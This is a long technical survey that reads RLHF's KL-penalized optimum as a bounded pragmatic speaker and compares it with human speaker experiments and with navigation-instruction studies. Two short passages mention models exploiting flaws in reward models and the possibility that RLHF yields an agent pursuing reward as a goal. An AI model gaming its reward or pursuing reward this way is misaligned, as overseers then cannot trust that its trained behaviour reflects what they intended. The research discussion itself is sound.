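5. Multiply by −β:
 J(S) = β log Z − β × KL(S ‖ S*)

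Z depends on S₀, R and β but not on S. Training can therefore increase J only by bringing S closer to S*, and J is highest when S equals S*. The same proof appears in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), which requires rewards to have an upper limit so that Z is finite. If S₀ is the base speaker and exp(R(u)/β) is proportional to the listener model, S* is exactly the product form of the bounded pragmatic speaker.

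Suppose the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.15, gives the third row of the table.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from S₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| S*, β = 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
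| S*, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| S*, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

The most likely utterance is A at β = 2, B at β = 1 and C at β = 0.5, so lowering β has much the same effect as raising the rationality parameter α in the Rational Speech Act model. The best speaker also keeps some variety because of the penalty. At β = 1, always saying C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30, compared with 0.50 for the unchanged model and 0.77 for S*.

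The self-listener is the special case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability, log S₀(u). Tomihari and Sato show that S* is then proportional to S₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is S₀² when β = 1.

### What Nguyen's reading adds to earlier work

Nguyen acknowledges that the mathematics is older. In a 2018 tutorial, the computer scientist Sergey Levine set out a framework called control as inference, which treats choosing good actions as inferring what an agent probably did, given that it acted optimally. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) applied this to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They define a yes-or-no variable for whether a text is "optimal" and give "yes" a probability of exp(R(u)), which requires rewards that are never positive. For example, if R(u) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, exp(R(u)) is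 the probability that it is inoffensive. Bayes' rule then turns S₀, the prior, into S*, the distribution of texts the model would write given that they are inoffensive. Training approximates S* by variational inference, which searches among distributions that are easy to use for one close to a distribution that is too hard to compute.

Korbak and colleagues use this result to explain the purpose of the penalty. Without it, the optimal policy gives all its probability to the text with the highest reward, or to several texts if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They cite losses of fluency and variety in systems for translation, summarization, dialogue and code. They also argue that matching a target distribution explains the success of RLHF better than maximizing reward does. Their reasons are that maximizing reward without the penalty damages models, and that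 some methods that match a target without reinforcement learning do about as well as RLHF. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) shows that RLHF is one case of a broader class of distribution-matching methods.

Nguyen keeps the formulas and reinterprets their quantities. The prior becomes a base speaker, and "this text is optimal" becomes "the listener takes this utterance as intended". The same formula then describes both a trained chatbot and a person playing a reference game. Nguyen finds this surprising because the people who developed RLHF were apparently not trying to imitate models of human cognition.

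This fit is less surprising given how little the derivation assumes. Any system that trades off a score against divergence from a default distribution will have an optimum of this form, and control as inference covers agents that don't communicate at all. The reason to call exp(R(u)/β) a listener therefore has to come from the data used to train R. Human judgements of the outputs provide some reason, although a reward model rates an utterance against one intention and does not predict which other intentions a listener might infer.

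### Amortized inference and slow and fast thinking

Computing S* directly is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible text. RLHF does the intensive computation during training, and the model then writes each answer in a single attempt. Cognitive scientists call this amortized inference, in which a thinker stores the results of earlier inferences so that later ones take less computation.

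Researchers have moved this computation both into training and out of it. Sampling from a sharpened distribution is slow, so Tomihari and Sato generated samples in advance and trained the model to imitate them. On reasoning tasks, the trained model could match or exceed the slow procedure with much less computation per answer. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, wanted the same target distribution S* for commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, so they sampled from it while the model was working. Their program runs several attempts at a task in parallel, and a small network predicts how well each will turn out. At intervals, the program drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones. In tests on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, it beat methods that only changed the prompt. With enough computation, it also beat models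 trained with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

Nguyen compares RLHF with the account of human thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), in which a quick, intuitive system works alongside a slow, deliberate one. In this comparison, the original language model and the reward model together form the slow system, the fine-tuned model is the fast system, and reinforcement learning transfers knowledge from the slow system to the fast one.

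The comparison holds for the time saved but is otherwise loose. A person can stop and think when an intuition seems wrong, whereas a chatbot trained with RLHF normally answers without consulting the reward model. The slow system also doesn't work anything out by itself during training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a repeated process in which the model in training writes responses, receives a score and a penalty for each, and is adjusted accordingly. Nguyen also sees this as a weakness, since a learner that receives only scores must make many attempts to learn which responses the slow system scores highly. He therefore calls RLHF a rudimentary version of the two-system design and suggests richer feedback, such as descriptions in words. The fast system also has to agree with the slow one in situations that did not come up in training, which the mathematics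 does not guarantee.

### Whether a form that fits every model predicts anything

If every language model is a bounded pragmatic speaker, applying that description to a particular model rules nothing out. This objection doesn't depend on the self-listener. If a base speaker gives every utterance a nonzero probability, dividing any other speaker's probabilities by the base speaker's gives a set of listener scores that makes the product form fit perfectly. For example, if training changes a model's probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the ratios are 1/3, 2/3 and 6, which become listener scores of 0.06, 0.11 and 1 when scaled so that the largest is 1. If the probabilities had changed to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 instead, a different set of scores would have fitted equally well.

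Nguyen concedes that the self-listener is trivial but argues that the description is still useful because it divides a single opaque model into parts that engineers can diagnose and improve separately. This is a fair defence of the framework as an engineering guide. Zhao and colleagues' method of measuring the two capabilities depends on this division, because they replace one part at a time with a human-level equivalent and calculate the gain. But a useful division may not correspond to anything in the system. An ordinary language model used as its own listener has only one set of parameters, so an engineer cannot improve its "listener" without changing its "base speaker".

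A better answer is to fix the parts before looking at the results. With S₀, R and β known from the training set-up, S* has no free parameters, and its predictions can be wrong. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which studies models that generate images, works out what follows if the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. If the original model is correct with probability q, the fully trained model is correct with probability p, where

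p / (1 − p) = exp(1/β) × q / (1 − q)

At β = 1, a success rate of 10% should rise to 23%, and one of 50% to 73%. No output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was, and outputs that the original model could never produce remain impossible. Dymetman points out that as β approaches zero, S* becomes the original model restricted to its correct outputs. With this kind of reward, correct outputs keep their relative probabilities at any β, so an answer that was twice as common as another stays twice as common.

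Some trained models violate these predictions. Since p is never lower than q, a model at S* that gets many attempts at a problem should be no less likely than the original to solve it at least once. Dymetman cites several studies in which reward training improved the success rate on a single attempt but reduced it over many attempts, sometimes below the original model's. Those models cannot have reached S* on the problems where this happened.

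Korbak and colleagues mention another regularity that their account does not explain. During RLHF, a model's average reward increases roughly in line with the square root of its divergence from S₀. In the example with three rewards, the optimal speakers come close to this pattern. Their gains in average reward are 1.00, 1.04 and 1.06 times the square root of the divergence for β = 2, 1 and 0.5. But those speakers are the end points of three training runs with different penalties, and the regularity concerns changes during a single run, which the formula for S* does not describe.

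### Where the equivalence stops

The formula for J holds for any speaker, but a trained model equals S* only if training finds the optimum. The network may be unable to represent S*, in which case training can at best find the closest distribution the network can represent. Dymetman shows that when β is small, the model that is closest by the training objective can have very little variety. In an example with three correct and two incorrect outputs, one candidate model is correct 93% of the time and preserves the original balance among the correct outputs. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. If β is below about 0.06, the second scores higher on the training objective, even though the first is much closer to the original model restricted to correct outputs.

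Software errors can also weaken the link. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that several open-source projects and papers miscalculated the effect of the KL penalty, so training did not enforce the penalty as intended.

Many developers now leave the penalty out, though practice in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as a common addition, while *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero and cites recent work that does the same. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists large training runs that succeeded without the penalty, including one whose developers argued that a model should be free to move far from its starting point if this improves its reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*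 (2026) omitted the penalty by default. When the researchers added it back at four strengths, the models exploited flaws in the reward much as before.

The derivation fails at β = 0 because its first step divides by β. The base speaker, S₀, also disappears from the objective. If many outputs tie for the highest score, every way of dividing probability among them is equally optimal, so the outcome depends on the training algorithm and the starting point. S₀ can still influence the result as the starting point, but it no longer acts as a prior that constrains the optimum. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the variety of a model's outputs kept declining when training had no KL penalty. The penalty preserved some variety but reduced accuracy on the training problems.

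Developers have also replaced the reward model in much of their training with automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program's tests. If they keep the penalty, the algebra is the same, and *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the same formula for the optimum. The word "listener" fits less well, because a software test checks whether a program works without predicting how anyone would interpret it. One could call the test itself the listener, since it accepts or rejects each output, but then the speaker learns from the real listener's verdicts and the formula needs no separate listener model.

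A model whose outputs matched S* in training might not compute them by combining a prior with a prediction about a listener. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss a similar uncertainty about RLHF in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. RLHF might produce a model that still predicts text, but only the kind that earns a high reward. Or it might produce an agent that pursues reward as a goal, perhaps by repurposing machinery that the original model used to predict goal-directed people. They call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and judge it "plausible, but uncertain". The two kinds of model could give the same answers throughout training and then behave differently in new situations. The derivation applies to both, because it concerns only the probabilities of outputs.

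## Experiments on human speakers

Psychologists had a two-step model of the human speaker almost sixty years before Zhao and colleagues proposed theirs. Seymour Rosenberg and Bertram Cohen published work on a word-communication task in 1964 and 1966. *Referential Communication* (Asher, 1978) describes the task in a review of the research that followed. A speaker and a listener see the same pair of words, such as "ocean" and "river". Only the speaker knows which word is the referent, the one to get across. The speaker gives a one-word clue, and the listener has to pick the referent.

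### Sampling and comparing words

Rosenberg and Cohen explained the choice of clue with a stochastic model, in which chance plays a part at each step:

1. The speaker samples a word that the referent brings to mind. The more often people give a word as an association to the referent alone, the more likely the speaker is to sample it.
2. The speaker compares how strongly the sampled word goes with the referent and with the other word. If it goes better with the referent, the speaker will probably say it. If it goes better with the other word, the speaker will probably reject it and return to step 1.

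Rosenberg and Cohen's speaker closely matches the bounded pragmatic speaker. The chance of sampling a word corresponds to the base speaker, and the chance of accepting it corresponds to the listener model. Drawing one candidate at a time and starting again after each rejection gives exactly the probabilities of the product form. Rosenberg and Cohen's speaker matches Zhao and colleagues' sampling form less closely, because it stops at the first word that seems good enough.

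Suppose "ocean" brings to mind "water" with probability 0.6, "waves" with 0.3 and "Atlantic" with 0.1. When "ocean" is paired with "dog", all three clues work, so the speaker accepts the first one that comes to mind and gives each clue with the same probability as it comes to mind. When "ocean" is paired with "river", the speaker might accept "water" 40% of the time, "waves" 90% and "Atlantic" always. Multiplying each clue's two probabilities gives 0.24, 0.27 and 0.10, so the speaker now says "waves" more often than "water" (44% to 39%). The speaker also needs 1.6 cycles on average instead of one.

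According to the model, then, word associations should predict people's clues when the two words in a pair are dissimilar but not when they are similar. Rosenberg and Cohen tested this by having one group of college students give associations to single words and another group give clues for pairs containing those words. Both predictions held, but the second is a weak test of the model, since almost any theory in which speakers consider the other word would make the same prediction. Asher cites a later experiment, by Smith in 1970, in which adults took longer to give clues for similar pairs. Repeated sampling explains the delay, whereas a speaker who always drew the same number of candidates would have no obvious reason to slow down.

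Asher accepts that speakers compare the two words but doubts that the comparison must come after sampling. An experienced speaker might notice at once that the pair is difficult and search only among words that distinguish "ocean" from "river". This search could produce the same final choices and could also take longer. In the bounded pragmatic speaker model, the context would then already have shaped the base speaker's proposals, so a separate check would add little.

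### Whether the check involves a listener

In the comparison step, the speaker consults their own word associations and doesn't need to think about another person. These associations predict the listener's choice only to the extent that the two people associate words in the same way. Rosenberg and Cohen's second step is therefore a minimal listener model that assumes the listener is like the speaker.

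Other experiments in Asher's review show that speakers do adapt to their audience. In 1968, Krauss, Vivekananthan and Weinheimer asked adults to name color chips, either so that they could identify the colors themselves later or so that someone else could. People who wrote for someone else used longer descriptions and more common words, and strangers identified the colors more accurately from those descriptions. Kingsbury reported the same year that passers-by on a Boston street gave fuller directions to a person whose accent was not local. The audience affected what speakers said in both experiments, but the results do not show at what point in planning their answers the passers-by took the accent into account. They might have thought of a short answer and rejected it, or the accent might have brought a long answer to mind from the start.

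Children's errors come closer to separating how speakers propose candidates from how they choose among them. In 1975, Asher and Parke gave the word-pair task to second-, fourth- and sixth-grade children. All were nearly perfect on dissimilar pairs, but on similar pairs the youngest did little better than chance. The youngest might not have compared the words, which would indicate weak pragmatic capability, or they might not have known a word that told the two apart, which would indicate weak search capability. Asher points out that the children's clues alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommends adding a recognition task. He also cites evidence that young children often fail to notice that a message is incomplete, which suggests that their ability to check a message is weak.

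Such failures do not come only from egocentrism, the tendency to take one's own point of view for granted, which Jean Piaget considered typical of young children. If they did, a child's poor clues should at least make sense to the child. Asher and Oden returned children's own clues to them two weeks later, when they no longer remembered the answers. Children whose clues had meant little to adults could make little use of them either. Their clues failed even with a listener who shared their point of view, so the problem was not that they had misjudged how someone else differed from them. Training studies support this conclusion. Chandler, Greenspan and Barenboim had one group of children practise taking roles in video dramas and another practise communication games. Both groups became better at taking other people's perspectives, but only the second improved much at communicating.

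### Speakers in reference games

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman revived the question in 2012 with an online experiment, published in *Science* in the paper that introduced the RSA model. Each participant saw a single display of three objects that varied in color, shape or texture. One group acted as speakers and another as listeners. A third group heard that the speaker had used an unknown word and guessed which object it referred to. Their guesses measured how much each object stood out. According to Goodman and Frank, participants answered by dividing an imaginary $100 among the options.

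Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, report that the original correlations between the model's predictions and average bets were 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. They then examine how much of the listeners' result depends on reasoning about the speaker. In about a third of the displays, the word was true of only one object, so listeners didn't have to reason. In another 40%, reasoning could not have resolved the ambiguity. Only about 17% allowed a listener to single out the intended object by reasoning about the speaker's alternatives.

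Sikos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,374 participants and compared RSA with the literal listener alone, with the prior set by how much each object stood out. The literal listener's predictions correlated slightly better with people's choices (0.89) than RSA's did (0.87). A display with a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot has the same structure as the desk game, so a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" should favor the blue boot, but participants split 49% to 51%. In a second experiment, 64% chose the blue boot on hearing "blue", but listeners showed no such preference for it on hearing "boot".

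The result for speakers held up. Their choices correlated with RSA's predictions at 0.93, and they strongly preferred the more informative word. For the blue mitt, 94% chose "mitt" over "blue", and for the green boot, 90% chose "green" over "boot". Predictions can correlate highly with choices and still be far off, because correlation measures only whether the two rise and fall together. With the rationality parameter α set to 1, as in the original study, RSA predicts that speakers will choose the more informative word only two-thirds of the time in both cases, far less often than these speakers did.

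We can use the same figures to roughly test the bounded pragmatic speaker. For the blue boot, where both words were equally informative, 68% of speakers chose the shape word, perhaps because nouns come more naturally than adjectives. We take 0.68 and 0.32 as the base probabilities of shape and color words, and use a literal listener as the listener model. When two candidates tie, the speaker says the one drawn first.

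| | "green" for the green boot | "mitt" for the blue mitt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 94% |
| Product form | 48% | 81% |
| Product form, listener score raised to the fourth power | 88% | 97% |
| Sampling form, N = 6 | 90% | 99.9% |

The plain product form gives far too much weight to the habit of using nouns. The other two forms both come reasonably close to the observed results, and a few careless answers would account for the remaining gaps. Two percentages are not enough to choose between them, particularly as these speakers picked words from a screen and didn't have to think of their own.

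Most reference games test only whether people can choose a good utterance, because the experimenter supplies the candidates, which the base speaker would otherwise have to generate. *Limits to the Rational Production of Discourse Connectives* (2021) suggests that showing speakers the listener's possible interpretations also matters. The study concerns connectives, words such as "but" and "since" that show how two statements relate. Speakers chose connectives with the listener's interpretation in mind when they could see the possible interpretations, but the effect disappeared when they had to imagine them.

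Evidence from less constrained language is mixed. *Informativity, topicality, and speech cost* compares models of how speakers choose between forms such as names and pronouns. Its simulations suggest that how informative a form is and how central the referent is to the conversation both matter, but that the models may not need a cost that favors short forms. In picture-description experiments, people were less likely to call Minnie Mouse "she" when Donald Duck was also present, although "she" could only have meant Minnie. The second character probably competes for the speaker's attention, so a choice that seems meant to help the listener can have another cause.

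### Differences between people

Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, gave each participant 66 trials instead of one, because a model can fit average behavior while describing few of the individuals. Speakers saw three creatures, one of them highlighted, and clicked on one of four pictures to send as a message. In simple trials, two of the messages were true of the highlighted creature, but one of these was also true of another creature. Speakers sent the unambiguous message 82% of the time.

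The complex trials required speakers to use a more sophisticated model of the listener. Suppose the speaker must indicate a green monster with a red hat, and the other two creatures are a robot with a red hat and a green monster with a blue hat. "Green monster" and "red hat" each fit two creatures, so a literal listener would do equally well with either. But there is no message for "robot", so a listener who thinks about the alternatives will tend to take "red hat" to mean the robot. A speaker who foresees this will send "green monster". Speakers chose the better message in only 53% of complex trials, which was not reliably more often than chance.

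Most of the speakers behaved as if addressing a literal listener, as RSA's speaker does. The listeners in a matching experiment varied far more, and no majority reasoned as RSA predicts. Yet when Franke and Degen averaged over everyone, RSA's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the choices. A March 2026 article, *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, likewise concludes from earlier work that people who play such games without preparation show no robust tendency towards the more sophisticated kind of listening.

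This is less of a problem for the bounded pragmatic speaker than for RSA's account of listeners. If many real listeners take words literally, a speaker who assumes they do will often predict their interpretations correctly. It may also be sensible for the speaker to save effort by not modeling any deeper reasoning.

Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, looked for abilities that might explain why listeners differ. They replaced the monsters with colored shapes because the earlier pictures had let some people find the right answer without the intended reasoning. The 167 participants also took two tests of each of three abilities. One test of theory of mind asked about the characters' feelings in a Hemingway story, and the other asked about the emotions in photographs of people's eyes.

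| Ability | Estimated effect (log-odds) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.38 |
| Working memory | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.22 |

People with better theory of mind and better logical reasoning drew more of the pragmatic inferences. The result for working memory is inconclusive, since its interval includes an effect as large as the estimate for logical reasoning. It also provides little evidence about whether speakers hold several candidate messages in mind, because the participants were listeners and the screen always showed them which messages had been available. Since the participants were listeners, the effect of theory of mind is only indirect evidence that speakers use a listener model.

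Mayn (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* that listeners interpret an ambiguous utterance differently depending on how competent and cooperative they think the speaker is, and that they revise this opinion quickly during an exchange. To be accurate, a speaker's model of the listener would therefore have to include the listener's changing opinion of the speaker.

### Planning first and adjusting later

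Speakers who take the listener into account might do so from the start or only after forming their own plan. In 1968 John Flavell and colleagues, whose work Asher reviews, described a speaker who first puts the information into words that make sense to themselves and then recodes it for the listener. An egocentric speaker skips the recoding. In 1996 William Horton and Boaz Keysar ran an experiment that tested whether speakers follow this order.

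In an experiment by Horton and Keysar, speakers described a shape to a listener while a second shape was visible either to both people or only to the speaker. Calling a circle "small" helps a listener who can see a larger circle nearby, but not one who can't. Speakers who had time used such comparisons more often when the listener could see both shapes. When speakers had to start quickly, this difference disappeared. Horton and Keysar concluded that a speaker's first plan for an utterance ignores what the listener knows, and that a slower process of monitoring and adjustment corrects it.

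This resembles the sampling form, though monitoring a plan for errors requires only one candidate. Speech repairs also fit the account. In later experiments, speakers often began a description and then corrected it to include something they had only just begun to share with the listener.

On the opposing view, the listener's perspective influences planning from the start, as one consideration among several. Time pressure might then weaken its influence, but this would not show that speakers normally consider it late. In 2018 Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller found that speakers' descriptions fell between those suited to their own knowledge and those suited to their partner's, and a probabilistic model that combined both perspectives reproduced this pattern. A speaker who combines perspectives in this way is closer to the product form, in which both factors act on the choice together. Researchers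 have had the same debate about listeners. *Processing Speaker-Specific Information in Two Stages During the Interpretation of Referential Precedents* (2020) compares one-stage and two-stage accounts of how listeners use their knowledge of who is speaking.

Memory could explain speakers' choices with less reasoning about the listener. A speaker who has used a description successfully tends to retrieve it again in a similar situation, and may judge that it fits because it comes to mind easily. Speakers who learn a routine in training often keep using it after the objects have changed, and so say too much or too little. If speakers rely on ease of retrieval instead of judging what the listener will understand, the two factors of the bounded pragmatic speaker are not independent, because an utterance with a high base probability would also receive a high score, whether or not anyone would understand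 it.

In conversation, speakers may also be able to leave part of the check to the real listener. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) object to theories in which the speaker alone chooses a description and succeeds simply by uttering it. People who are talking have little time to plan or revise, but unlike writers, they can offer a provisional description, see whether the listener accepts it, and then repair or extend it. In the study's task, pairs of people arranged the same twelve abstract figures six times. Speakers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the last. A bounded pragmatic speaker does all its selection before it says anything, so the model suits written instructions better than this kind of exchange.

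### The number of samples

Even if people propose candidates and check them, they may not propose many. The idea that a few samples are enough comes from research on judgment. Bayesian models often describe people's average behavior well, although exact Bayesian calculation is usually impractical. In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) note that individual decisions often look as if they rest on one or a few samples from the relevant distribution. They find that making many quick decisions from very few samples may be the best policy in the long run, given the time sampling takes.

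Suppose someone makes a long series of choices between two options, and the probability that the first is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person imagines the outcome a few times and goes with the majority. Acting on a decision takes ten times as long as imagining the outcome once.

| Samples per decision | Correct decisions | Correct decisions per 1,000 units of time |
|---|---|---|
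| 1 | 66.7% | 61 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 54 |
| 11 | 73.1% | 35 |

Perfect knowledge of the probabilities would raise accuracy only to 75%. Most of the benefit comes from the first sample, and in this example taking one sample is the best policy unless acting takes more than 39 times as long as sampling.

In 2016 the psychologists Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater took the idea further and proposed that the brain only draws samples, without representing or calculating probabilities. This would explain how people can seem Bayesian on average and still make elementary mistakes with probabilities. *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain* applies the hypothesis to half a century of findings on biased judgment, with samples from memory or mental simulation. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei make a related point about predictions of everyday quantities such as human lifespans, which look optimal when averaged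 over many people even though each person may know only a small sample of cases.

None of this work measures how people produce language, and its samples differ from those in the bounded speaker model. Vul and colleagues consider samples from a posterior distribution, which already takes the evidence into account. A speaker who worked the same way would draw an utterance from the product form, which already includes the listener model, so even a single draw would be pragmatic. Zhao and colleagues' speaker draws from the base speaker instead, so the listener model has no effect when there is only one draw. Evidence that one sample is often enough in other tasks therefore cannot show how many candidates a speaker considers.

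The base speaker and the preference for informative words have the most direct support from human experiments. Rosenberg and Cohen measured the base speaker with a separate group of people, and the reference games confirm the preference for informative words, at least for short lists of words. Speakers also adapt to particular listeners, though researchers dispute how early they do so and how much of this adaptation is memory. The best-of-N procedure is borrowed from the general sampling hypothesis. The word-pair experiments are its nearest test in language, and a model of a speaker who tries one candidate at a time fits their results at least as well as best-of-N does.

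## Experiments in which people follow machine-written instructions

Experimenters can routinely replace a machine speaker's listener model with a better one, because the model is a separate program and the candidate utterances are saved. They cannot do this with a human speaker. The real listener can still be a person, who either reaches the right place or doesn't. Such experiments can therefore investigate whether a speaker's success is limited more by the utterances it proposes or by how it judges them, a question that studies of human speakers leave open.

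### Adding a listener to a neural speaker

*Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* describes a system that samples captions and chooses among them mainly by a listener model's score. In the final test, people using its captions picked the right picture 81% of the time. They were right 64% of the time with captions from the base speaker alone, and 69% with captions from an earlier kind of system that was trained to prefer captions that told pictures apart.

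The same researchers tried to get rid of the sampling by training another network on the captions that the full system had chosen, so that it could write such captions in a single attempt. On a set of pictures where the base speaker scored 66% and the full system 83%, the new network scored 69%, a gain that could be due to chance. Either the network was too shallow to imitate the procedure, or the random pairs of pictures in its training data were too easy to tell apart for it to learn anything from them.

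Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, moved from single captions to instructions with several steps. In one task, people walked a route through a simulated maze of hallways. In the others, they poured and mixed the contents of beakers, moved figures about a scene, or arranged shapes. For each step, the base speaker proposed up to 20 wordings, and the system chose the one with the highest weighted product of the base speaker's and the listener model's probabilities. For each task, three people followed each of 50 sets of instructions.

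| Task | Base speaker | With a listener model | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway routes | 62.8% | 75.2% | 73.2% |
| Beakers | 29.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Figures | 31.3% | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| Shapes | 60.0% | 88.0% | 66.0% |

In the shapes task, the machine's instructions worked better than people's. In one example that shows why, a human writer and the base speaker both told the reader to add a shape back without saying where, while the system with a listener model gave the position.

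A group of networks often does better than one, so the improvement might have come from the extra networks rather than the listener's role. Fried and colleagues checked this by giving each system ten networks. In the beaker task, ten base speakers scored 30.7%, while a mixture of speakers and listeners scored 74.7%. They also found that a standard automatic measure, which counts the words and phrases a text shares with human-written instructions, was a poor substitute for human followers. In the hallway and beaker tasks, adding the listener model slightly lowered this measure, although people followed the instructions far more successfully.

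They worried that the listener networks, which learned from instructions people had written for particular actions, might give unreliable scores to text unlike those instructions, such as an ungrammatical sentence.

### Guiding people through buildings

Zhao and colleagues used Matterport3D, a simulator based on photographs of real interiors. A person in the simulator stands at a point in a building, looks around in every direction, and moves to a neighboring point. The routes came from Room-to-Room, a dataset for which online workers wrote three instructions per route, each about 29 words long. A speaker receives the views and movements along a route and has to write instructions for it.

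They trained three speakers on this dataset. One was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that had already learned English from other text. The other two started with random parameters: an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence item by item, and a small Transformer, the architecture behind most later language models.

The researchers tested 16 systems, counting the human writers and the modified versions of the speakers. People followed each system's instructions for 75 routes, for a total of 1,200 instructions. The researchers recruited 213 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each task consisted of six routes, including one with easy human-written instructions, and the researchers accepted only people who reached the right place on that route.

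The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of people who finish within three meters of the intended destination. The main measure, normalized dynamic time warping (NDTW), compares the whole path with the intended one. It matches the points of the two paths in order, letting one path wait while the other catches up, and picks the matching with the smallest total distance D. If the intended route has n points, then

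NDTW = exp( −D / (n × 3 meters) )

Suppose a route has six points. A follower keeps to it for the first four, takes a wrong turn, and is three meters off at the fifth and six meters off at the last. D is 9 meters, so NDTW is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. This is usually multiplied by 100, which gives a score of 61 for a walk that counts as a failure under the success rate. A follower who strays by an average of three meters per point scores 37.

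With human-written instructions, people scored 71.0 points and 76% of them reached the destination. The Transformer was the best of the machine speakers, with 49.4 points and a success rate of 54.7%. The LSTM scored 45.3 and GPT-2 only 37.7.

### Replacing one part with a human

To find out what limited these speakers, Zhao and colleagues replaced either the search or the listener model with a human-level equivalent. They call the resulting rise in score the *prospective performance gain* for that part. A speaker with human-level search has a human-quality instruction available but still chooses by its own scores. If the listener model is replaced instead, the speaker has only its own eleven candidates but chooses among them using human judgment.

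| Speaker | Original | Human-level search | Human-level listener model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37.7 | 44.4 (+6.7) | 72.9 (+35.2) |
| LSTM | 45.3 | 46.5 (+1.2) | 76.2 (+30.9) |
| Transformer | 49.4 | 53.3 (+3.9) | 75.2 (+25.8) |

Better candidates helped very little, while better judgment raised all three speakers slightly above the human writers' score of 71.0. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the speakers already search about as well as people do but lack pragmatic capability.

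The original speakers served as their own listener models, scoring each instruction by the probability they assigned to it, which makes the size of the second gain less surprising. These networks had learned to imitate human wording, and their training did not cover what a reader would do next. The experiment shows that the probability of an instruction is a poor guide to whether people can follow it.

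The two gains also depend on each other, because a speaker that cannot recognize a good instruction will gain little from having one in the pool. The small gains from human-level search would therefore have appeared whether the speaker's own candidates were good or bad. Only the last column of the table provides evidence that those candidates were good.

That column depends on a ranking of the eleven candidates. The appendix describes in detail how people followed instructions, but it doesn't explain how the candidates were ranked. If people walked the route once for each candidate, and the same walks were used both to choose the best candidate and to score it, luck would inflate the result. Suppose all eleven instructions are equally mediocre and each gets a follower to the destination half the time. At least one of the eleven followers will then arrive in 99.95% of cases, and the speaker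 will seem to have had an excellent instruction.

This probably did not happen in such a crude form. Walking every candidate for 75 routes and three speakers would take 2,475 walks, more than twice the 1,200 instructions that people tested, and the scores are well short of perfect. People may have compared the candidates with the intended route before new followers tested the chosen ones, in which case the scores are sound. Yet some inflation would explain why machine speakers with human judges did better than human writers. Zhao and colleagues have published the instructions with the followers' scores, so others can check.

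Even after a large correction, the listener model would probably still be the weaker part, since the smallest gain from improving it is almost four times the largest gain from improving search. The claim that the speakers' search was already as good as a human's is less secure, because a five-point correction would put all three speakers level with the human writers or below them.

### Machine followers as listener models

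A finished product cannot rely on a human judge, so Zhao and colleagues instead used programs that other researchers had built to follow navigation instructions as judges. Such a program follows each candidate instruction through the simulated building several times. The candidate's score is the average similarity between those paths and the intended route, so an instruction that brings the program close to the goal gets partial credit.

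They used an ensemble of ten such programs, each trained on a different random 90% of the data, because networks trained this way tend to agree about familiar text and disagree about unfamiliar text. Suppose a garbled instruction leads one program along the right route, for a score of 0.95, while the other nine take wrong routes and score 0.3. A speaker relying on the first program alone would choose this instruction over a plain one that all ten programs follow well enough to score 0.6. The garbled instruction's average score across the ensemble is only 0.37, so a speaker using that average would choose the plain one.

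| Listener model | GPT-2 | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 45.3 | 49.4 |
| One VLN-BERT | 38.9 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Ten EnvDrop-CLIP | 37.8 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| Ten recurrent VLN-BERT | 43.4 | 56.4 | 54.2 |

The single program made two of the three speakers worse. Its design differed from that of the programs in the ensembles, so the table alone cannot show that the number of programs made the difference. However, in a separate comparison, an ensemble of ten recurrent VLN-BERTs also did better than one. The best result was 57.3 points, for the Transformer with ten EnvDrop-CLIP followers.

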